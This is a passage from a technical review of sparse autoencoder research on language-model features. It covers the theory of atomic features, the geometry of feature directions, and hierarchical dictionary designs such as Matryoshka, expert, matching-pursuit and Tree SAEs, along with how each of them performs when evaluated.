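The best choice is $s = \lVert r\rVert - \lambda$, which lowers the loss by $(\lVert r\rVert - \lambda)^2$. Widening the dictionary therefore keeps lowering the loss until no input has an error above $\lambda$. On artificial cross-shaped data, this happened early, and a dictionary with room for 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Activations from real text seldom lie on exactly the same ray, so their dictionary would grow towards a list of the training inputs.

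The stopping point depends on the sample of text and on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. A lower loss therefore can't show that a larger dictionary is closer to the model's own units. However, SAEs in use are far narrower than this limit, and the argument relies on a penalty for the strength of activations, whereas Top-K SAEs restrict how many latents are active.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build a more hopeful theory on such a restriction. They postulate that a model has a fixed stock of $M$ directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and forms every representation from at most $K$ of them with non-negative strengths. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, they also require

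$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two lists of $K$ features has at most $2K$ such entries, so two different lists can never produce the same representation. This rules out some geometries. Any three vectors in a plane have a combination that adds up to zero, so if $K$ is at least 2, seven days that lie exactly in one plane can't be seven atomic features.

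If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense: any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least $2K$ entries for some of them. This doesn't show that atomic features exist, but a second theorem makes the idea testable. It concerns SAEs with $m$ latents, fewer than the number of atomic features, that may use $K$ at a time. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the most common feature first. On sufficiently varied data, a nearly optimal SAE recovers every feature with

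$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Common features should therefore appear first and remain as the dictionary grows. The guarantee is modest. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents, times an unknown constant.

A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. A large enough SAE should then have latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and the child, although their directions aren't unique. For a parent $p$, a child $c$ and any $\mu \ge 0$,

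$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \mu a_p).$$

Both sides use two latents with the same firing pattern, but the child's direction differs, so the angle between a parent's and a child's latent is poor evidence about the angle in the model. Dorrell's result that a parent can't keep such a latent depends on a penalty for total activation. There is no such penalty here, so merging helps only when $K$ is too small for both.

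Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on 90 million texts, using two embedding models from the Gemini and Llama families.

| Prediction | Result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE have matches in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents did | Few latents persist |
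| SAEs trained on different texts share latents | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for the directions of greatest variance | No more overlap than for the directions of greatest variance |
| Large SAEs have latents for both parents and children | For word beginnings, places and species, average F1 was highest at the two largest sizes | Parents that disappear never return |

The largest Gemini dictionary also contained chains of latents such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Some parent latents disappeared as the dictionaries grew, then came back. In the SAE with 512 latents, a general latent for "a" fired on at least 88% of inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, each of these beginnings had its own latent, and the general one fired on only 24–39% of the inputs. With 131,072 latents, the general one fired on more than 93%. However, the small SAEs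 could have only 32 latents active at once, while the largest could have 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the general latent no longer fired less at the middle size. The drop therefore seems to have happened because too few latents could be active, not because of the dictionary's size.

Nobody knows $K$ or $M$ for a real model, which makes the theory hard to refute. If a parent stayed missing, a defender could blame the sparsity setting or ask for a larger dictionary. Broad latents might also persist because texts fall into common topics that any clustering method would keep finding. Peng and colleagues partly answer this by showing that k-means, a standard clustering method, produces ever smaller clusters as their number grows, while larger SAEs keep about as many broad latents as small ones. But they used only embedding models, so the theory still needs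 to be tested on the token activations inside language models, which supply much of the evidence for absorption and unstable latents.

### Mendel's argument about positions

The atomic theory would also explain why related latents point in similar directions. A latent in a small SAE may mix several atomic features, which Peng and colleagues call a molecule. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, for example, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest dictionary. Molecules that share an atomic feature point in similar directions, and this similarity should fade as the molecules split into their atomic features. Among latents for initial letters such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. If latents for meanings behave like these spelling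 latents, much of their arrangement is a side effect of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse.

In an essay written at Apollo Research, Jake Mendel takes a different view of the arrangement. He imagines an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly and has an exact label for each latent. Someone who knew only the labels and when each latent fires could build a substitute space by giving the latents random, nearly orthogonal directions. If directions overlap only because the space is crowded, as superposition implies, the substitute should be as useful to a model as the original. Mendel thinks it would be less useful, because the original directions aren't arranged randomly. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and two-dimensional maps of SAE directions show related latents near each other. The full table of directions would make an exact copy possible, but Mendel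 doesn't count a table that nobody understands as an explanation.

Mendel also suggests how SAEs could succeed even if models don't build activations from features. In a space where distance reflects difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and other boats. An SAE could then find latents for "blue" and "boat" because the sentences form these clusters. Such latents might also persist across dictionary sizes, as the atomic theory predicts.

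### Parallelograms, lobes and semantic scales

Li and colleagues measured the arrangement of SAE directions in Gemma-2-2B at three scales. At the smallest, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but their first search found mostly noise. They then examined the model's early activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. The differences between paired words varied most with word length, which distorted the comparison of Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern. Removing such distractions made the parallelograms much clearer. However, they did this with linear discriminant analysis, which chooses a projection that brings pairs with the same relation together, so the method itself produces some of the improvement.

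The middle-scale analysis grouped the 16,000 latents of an SAE by which ones fired in the same 256-token stretches, without using their directions. The latents in each group, called a lobe, also lay close together in space, and one lobe was for mathematics and code. These groups matched groups based on cosine similarity at a level 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. That rules out chance but doesn't measure how strong the relation is.

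Li and colleagues find that the cloud of directions is stretched at the largest scale. The variance along each axis falls as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.24 in the first and last layers they report. On the fitted curve, the hundredth axis has about 11% of the first axis's variance in layer 12 and 33% near either end. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information, but they don't explain the structure's origin.

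In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared the geometry with human judgements, which none of these measurements does. They used 360 words and 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. In a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, about 24 people rated each word on each scale. For the models, they averaged activations over four prompts about each word. They built an axis for each scale by averaging the differences between the two words in ten antonym pairs, then measured each word's position along it.

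In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations between these positions and the human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8, depending on the scale. When axes pointed in similar directions, people's ratings on the corresponding scales were also correlated. The three strongest components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. They would have explained about 9% if all axes had been orthogonal and equally long. The strongest component closely matched the survey's general contrast between good and bad.

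These axes come from chosen antonyms, not from an SAE. "Beautiful" and "kind" are both favourable words, so their axes could overlap by sharing a third feature for being favourable. Everyday concepts can therefore overlap even if the dictionary's features are nearly orthogonal.

### Correlated features under compression

A defender of feature lists could reply to Mendel that the arrangement merely reflects which features occur together. The best support for this reply is *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words each Wikipedia passage contained. With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. In a smaller experiment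 with 12 features, such structure disappeared once each feature had its own dimension.

The overlaps in these networks can also help reconstruct the input. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" always occur together and share a single dimension, each with a vector of length 0.71. The network reconstructs a word by summing the dot products of its vector with the vectors of all the words present. Here each word contributes 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to the other, so both come out at 1. If "Christmas" occurs alone, both come out at 0.5, the kind of error described earlier for "Christmas in July". Prieto and colleagues show that networks using this kind of overlap need much smaller weights, which is why penalising large weights favours it.

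The reply is right that compression and correlations can produce clusters and circles without any further purpose, but this doesn't show that the overlap is useless or that a plain list of labels is enough. A full record of which latents fire together might let someone rebuild much of the arrangement, but for a dictionary of 16,384 latents it would have about 134 million entries. Mendel is unsure whether anyone could be said to understand such a table.

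*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlaps that merely save space from those that reflect a relation. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions only because texts rarely mention both. In the paper's invented example of a meaningful arrangement, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" lie on a separate axis. The five directions contain this grouping, but a list of their labels omits it. The corners of the triangle are all equally far apart, so the triangle doesn't show that paper beats rock.

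Only interventions can show whether a model depends on an overlap between axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered words along one axis and asked the model to rate them on another. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of axes, this side effect grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes, though all steering effects were much weaker in the 70B model. The overlaps therefore affect the output, but possibly only because each added vector has a component along the other axis. The experiment doesn't show that the overlaps help the model process ordinary text.

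The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence for Mendel's view, because the attention heads that compare counts with line widths depend on how the counts are arranged. If the counts had random directions, a single rotation could no longer line up each count with the right line width, even if every latent kept its label and fired on the same tokens. There is no comparable evidence that the model uses the position of the mathematics and code lobes.

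## Dictionaries built to represent hierarchy, and how well they do

In an ordinary SAE, sparsity favours merging a parent's direction into each child's latent, so the parent's latent stops firing when a child's latent fires. Several newer designs are meant to keep the parent's latent active by changing what the dictionary must reconstruct, the order in which latents are chosen, or the conditions for a latent to fire.

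### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first part of the list to work as a dictionary of its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents also had to reconstruct each activation without the rest, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from falling out of use, the loss is the sum of the errors at all five sizes $m$:

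$$L = \sum_m \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

Each latent has the same activation $z_i$ at every size, so a parent can't be on in the small dictionary and off in the large one. Suppose the small dictionary contains only "animal", with direction $a$, and the large one adds "bird". If the animal latent is off for a bird, $a + w$, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is on, the error is 1. The large dictionary can reconstruct the bird exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the small dictionary's error for every bird, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity. But this penalty only arises if one of the five cut-offs separates parent and child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every dictionary contains both, so absorption doesn't add this error.

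With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5% for first letters, compared with 49% for a standard SAE. It also used one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE split each letter over three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

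The nested loss can also change what a parent's latent represents. Suppose every animal belongs to one of three equally common kinds, with activations $a + w_1$, $a + w_2$ and $a + w_3$, where all four directions are orthogonal and have length one. If one latent has to reconstruct all three activations, its best direction is $a$ plus the average of the $w_i$. The children's latents then only have to supply the differences from that average, and these differences have pairwise cosines of −0.5.

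In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in artificial data with 20 concepts on two levels. ReLU and Top-K-style SAEs absorbed the parents but kept the similarities between siblings. A Matryoshka SAE kept the parents separate but gave siblings negative similarities that weren't in the data. In a language model, these negative similarities might not be a distortion, because Park et al. expect the steps from a parent to its children to point away from one another.

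### Experts beneath each parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE's structure. A top-level SAE selects the parents, and each parent has a small SAE, called an expert, for its children. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with 361 parents, each with 16 children. For every input, the top level selects 32 parents, and each selected parent's expert contributes one child.

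A child can't replace its own parent in this design, because its expert only runs if the top level has selected the parent. The child could still take over part of the parent's direction and leave the parent weakly active. On the outputs of the image model CLIP, the expert SAE left 11.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.0% for a Top-K SAE of about the same size. The gap was larger on another image model, DINOv2, where the figures were 26.5% and 20.3%.

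### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues instead change the encoder. They use matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that chooses latents in sequence. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder $r$ and repeats three operations:

$$j = \arg\max_i\, d_i \cdot r, \qquad z_j = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z_j d_j.$$

At each step, the encoder finds the latent that best matches the remainder, records the strength of the match and subtracts that latent's contribution. Suppose that a bird has the activation $2a + w$ and the dictionary contains an animal latent $a$ and a bird latent $w$. Their dot products with the activation are 2 and 1, so the encoder picks $a$ first, which leaves $w$ for the next step. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just used. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the region where a latent fires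 need not be a half-space.

In tests by Grandien and colleagues, this encoder left 6.1% of the variance unexplained when reconstructing CLIP's outputs, about half as much as the Top-K SAE did. On artificial data from Costa and colleagues, it was the only design that recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities between siblings, as long as siblings weren't too similar.

But the procedure does not prevent a dictionary from merging parent and child. If the dictionary contains a latent in the direction of $2a + w$, scaled to length one, that latent has a dot product of 2.24 with the bird. It is therefore selected before "animal" and leaves nothing for "animal" to reconstruct. Training can favour such a latent because it frees a step for another latent. *Tree SAE* reports results on GPT-2 small that are consistent with this argument. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction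 of the designs compared, but more absorption and splitting than a plain Top-K SAE.

### A tree that changes during training

The design proposed in *Tree SAE*, from May 2026, arranges latents in layers and gives each one either a parent in an earlier layer or a place directly under the root. Latents under the root can fire freely. Any other latent fires only if its parent does:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

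This rule alone would allow meaningless parent-child pairs. In one trained dictionary, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" was also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. To discourage such pairs, the loss has the same nested form as in a Matryoshka SAE. Each layer, together with the layers above it, must reconstruct the activation, which encourages a parent to supply part of what its children represent.

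Every few thousand training steps, the method recalculates how many children each parent should have. It adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires, divides that total by the number of children the parent would have after gaining one, and gives the next child to the parent with the highest result. If two parents have totals of 12 and 5, for example, and there are three children to place, the first two go to the first parent and the last to the second. The method moves only latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. In one comparison, 8% of the latents in one layer never came into use without this procedure, compared with almost none when it was used.

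On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than either Matryoshka or Top-K SAEs. They also had more parent–child pairs in which both directions were among the five most similar to a linear classifier for the child's concept. That comparison favours the Tree SAE, since its training encourages such pairs, but some pairs in its own tree still failed the test. Its dictionaries also had more unused latents than the others. The firing rule prevents absorption only by a parent's assigned children, so a latent for "short" placed directly under the root could still absorb "starts with S".

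### Requirements for a hierarchy, tested on images

Each of these designs came with its own measure of success, so Grandien and colleagues drew up a common list of requirements, with a score for each.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's inputs resemble one another more than the parent's do |
| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the inputs that activate them most |
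| An active child implies an active parent | $P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$ |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | $P(z_{\text{parent}} \ge z_{\text{child}} \mid \text{both active})$ |
| A parent usually appears with a child | $P(\text{some child active} \mid \text{parent active})$ |
| Parent and child strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, on inputs where a child is active |

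They used only image data, training SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 and on the activations for image patches in Gemma-4 E2B, which handles both text and images. They didn't test the Tree SAE. Only the expert SAE comes with explicit links between parents and children. For the others, the researchers linked two latents if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. This guarantees a high score on the third requirement, so the other scores are more informative.

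The comparison includes another kind of Matryoshka SAE, which nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. It has to reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on. The table gives the results for CLIP, and the trends were similar for the other two models.

| Design | Variance unexplained | Latents in the hierarchy | Of these, at the third level or deeper | Quality of the hierarchy |
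|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 | Children specific and siblings similar, but strengths inconsistent |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 | More consistent activation, but mostly broad latents |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 | More consistent activation and several levels |
| Latents in separate groups, not nested | 13.6% | 974 | 3 | No better than Top-K |
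| Experts | 11.5% | 6,137 | 0 | Parents and children active together, but children less specific than parents |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | No links found |

The expert SAE shows that correct activation patterns don't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. Almost none of its links had a child that was more specific than its parent. Chance would give about half, and a hand-built hierarchy of image classes scored 94%. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. This result may not apply to expert SAEs trained on text.

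Matching pursuit, by contrast, reconstructed well but gave no usable links between parent and child latents. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked its latents by the similarity of their activations, a parent was active in only 12% of the cases where its child was.

### Soft absorption

The scores also reveal a gradual kind of absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. Suppose that the model represents birds as $a + sw$, where $s$ is the strength of the bird component. If the bird latent adds half a unit of $a$ for every unit of $w$, the animal latent only has to supply the rest:

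| Strength of the bird component, $s$ | Part of $a$ from the bird latent | Part of $a$ from the animal latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model represents "animal" equally strongly in all three rows, but someone reading the animal latent would conclude that the representation weakens. Grandien and colleagues found that parent and child activations were positively correlated on average in every design that produced a hierarchy. Each of these designs still had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened. Matryoshka training reduced complete absorption but didn't remove this weakening.

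A low score doesn't always mean the dictionary is flawed. A parent may be weaker than its child because the model's step from "animal" to "bird" is longer than its vector for "animal". Grandien and colleagues also point out that a picture can be clear evidence of an egg but only weak evidence of a chicken, so they apply these requirements to averages rather than to every image.

### From human concepts to latents and back

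Zhang and colleagues also tested their 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which are plain ReLU and Top-K SAEs, on a system of 1,628 human concepts, each a set of tokens. Most concepts were defined by spelling, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", but some were word lists, such as weekdays and countries. As in their test of single letters, they matched each concept to the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. When one concept contained another, they checked whether the matching latents were nested in the same way.

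The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from pairs of latents in which one fired on at least 70% of the other's tokens. A language model wrote a rule for each latent, and they tested on new tokens whether the narrower one was a special case of the broader one.

| What should be preserved | From human concepts to latents | From latents to human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0.8% of nested pairs stay nested | 70% of pairs are meaningful if the broader latent fires on under 1% of tokens |
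| Conjunction | The latent for "A and B" matches the overlap of the latents for A and B in 0–4% of cases | A rule describes the overlap of two latents well for 31% of pairs |
| Return to the starting point | 0.3% of all concepts, 6% of letters | 46% of the rules written for latents |

The 0.8% covers 58,104 comparisons. In 39% of them, both concepts had the same latent, so the distinction between them was lost. In 29%, neither latent contained the other, and in most of the rest, the larger concept had no suitable latent. Concept size doesn't explain the failures to nest, because the share of pairs that weren't nested fell from 27% to 1.4% when the researchers replaced two-letter beginnings with random subsets of the same size.

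Many of these failures occur because the latent for a letter also responds when that letter comes second in a word. Words beginning with "tw", for example, fall under the latents for both "t" and "w". In one dictionary the latent for "w" was narrower, so "tw" ended up under "w". Hierarchies of meaning had similar problems. Weekdays and months often had their own latents, but these fell outside the latent for time. Across all such word lists, only 12% of the pairs stayed nested.

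The high figure in the other direction applies to few latents. The test of narrow parents used 40 parent-child pairs, such as latents for Reuters and CNN under a latent for news media. But 87% of child latents had a parent that fired on more than 10% of all tokens, and only 3% of the tested pairs of that kind were meaningful. For conjunctions, the researchers chose 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. In one pair, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of arranging and sorting overlapped on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". The two directions aren't directly comparable, because a language model can write a rule for almost any set of tokens, while a human concept has to match an existing latent.

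A dictionary preserves some hierarchy for purely mathematical reasons. Suppose a latent counts for a concept only if it fires on every token of that concept. Then any latent that counts for "animal" also counts for "bird", so the tokens on which all the "bird" latents fire together lie within the corresponding set for "animal". This is true of any dictionary, even a random one, so it is not evidence about the effects of training. It also has little practical use, because under this strict rule the larger concept had no usable latent in 96% of the nested pairs. The 70% threshold does not guarantee that pairs stay nested, so the figures in the table are findings about real dictionaries.

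### Exclusion between siblings

None of the designs learns which siblings exclude each other. The expert SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested comes closest because each expert contributes only one child, so "bird" and "fish" could never fire together under the same parent. But the rule would also stop "musician" and "mother" from firing together if both were children of "person", although someone can be both. And if a text mentioned a bird and a fish, an "animal" expert could represent only one of them.

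In a Tree SAE, children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average. The paper presents this as evidence that siblings represent different things, but the design doesn't prevent them from firing together. As with any SAE, the rate can also be low because the concepts are rare.

Matching pursuit prevents some latents from firing when their concept is absent. If the latents for "bird" and "fish" have a cosine of 0.5, an activation that points exactly along "bird" gives "fish" a score of 0.5 at first and zero after the method subtracts "bird". The same would happen with any two similar latents, including a parent and its child, although both can still fire if both directions are present. Costa and colleagues warn that their method may be a poor match for categorical structure.

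Grandien and colleagues don't require exclusion either. Their scores measure whether at least one child is active, so a dictionary that represented every bird as also a fish could still score well.

### Whether the tree comes from the model

The best evidence for these designs comes from the first-letter test. When a Matryoshka SAE recovers a first letter that a linear classifier finds but a standard SAE misses, it corrects an error that sparse training introduced. This is evidence for individual parent latents, but not for the links between them.

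The parent-child links depend heavily on the designer's choices. An expert SAE always has two levels and the same number of children per parent, whatever the model represents. A Tree SAE assigns children partly by how much error a parent leaves, and gives each child at most one parent, so it can't represent "tw" falling under both "t" and "w". Absorption may not fit a tree either. In one dictionary studied by Zhang and colleagues, a single latent accounted for most of the absorption from "starts with S" and responded to "st" anywhere in a word. Only 56% of the tokens it fired on began with "s", so it overlapped with the supposed parent instead of lying inside it. This was typical of the absorbing latents they found, although a latent that fires where its parent doesn't is unlikely to lie inside that parent anyway.

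Even in plain SAEs, the apparent hierarchy changes with the number of active latents. In the largest Top-K dictionaries in that study, a letter's main latent fired alongside a more specific one 41% of the time with 40 active latents, 91% with 160 and 99% with 640. But with 640, the main latent also fired on at least half the words for each of about nine letters. A high rate of joint firing can therefore result from an overly broad main latent rather than from hierarchy.

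Links found after training can reveal relationships in the model that nobody specified in advance. In one of the Matryoshka SAEs trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a parent latent for "pool" with children for swimming pools and billiard tables. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and English uses the same word for both, though they look nothing alike and a hand-built tree of objects would have kept them apart.

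To show that a link belongs to the model, researchers would first have to find it again in other training runs. The hierarchies in the image study had similar sizes in three runs, but they may not have contained the same links. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across runs or levels of sparsity. As with single latents, recurrence alone wouldn't be enough. A useful control would be to train each design on artificial activations with no hierarchy and count the links it finds. Researchers could then change a parent's component in a real model and check whether the output changes for its children but not for unrelated concepts.
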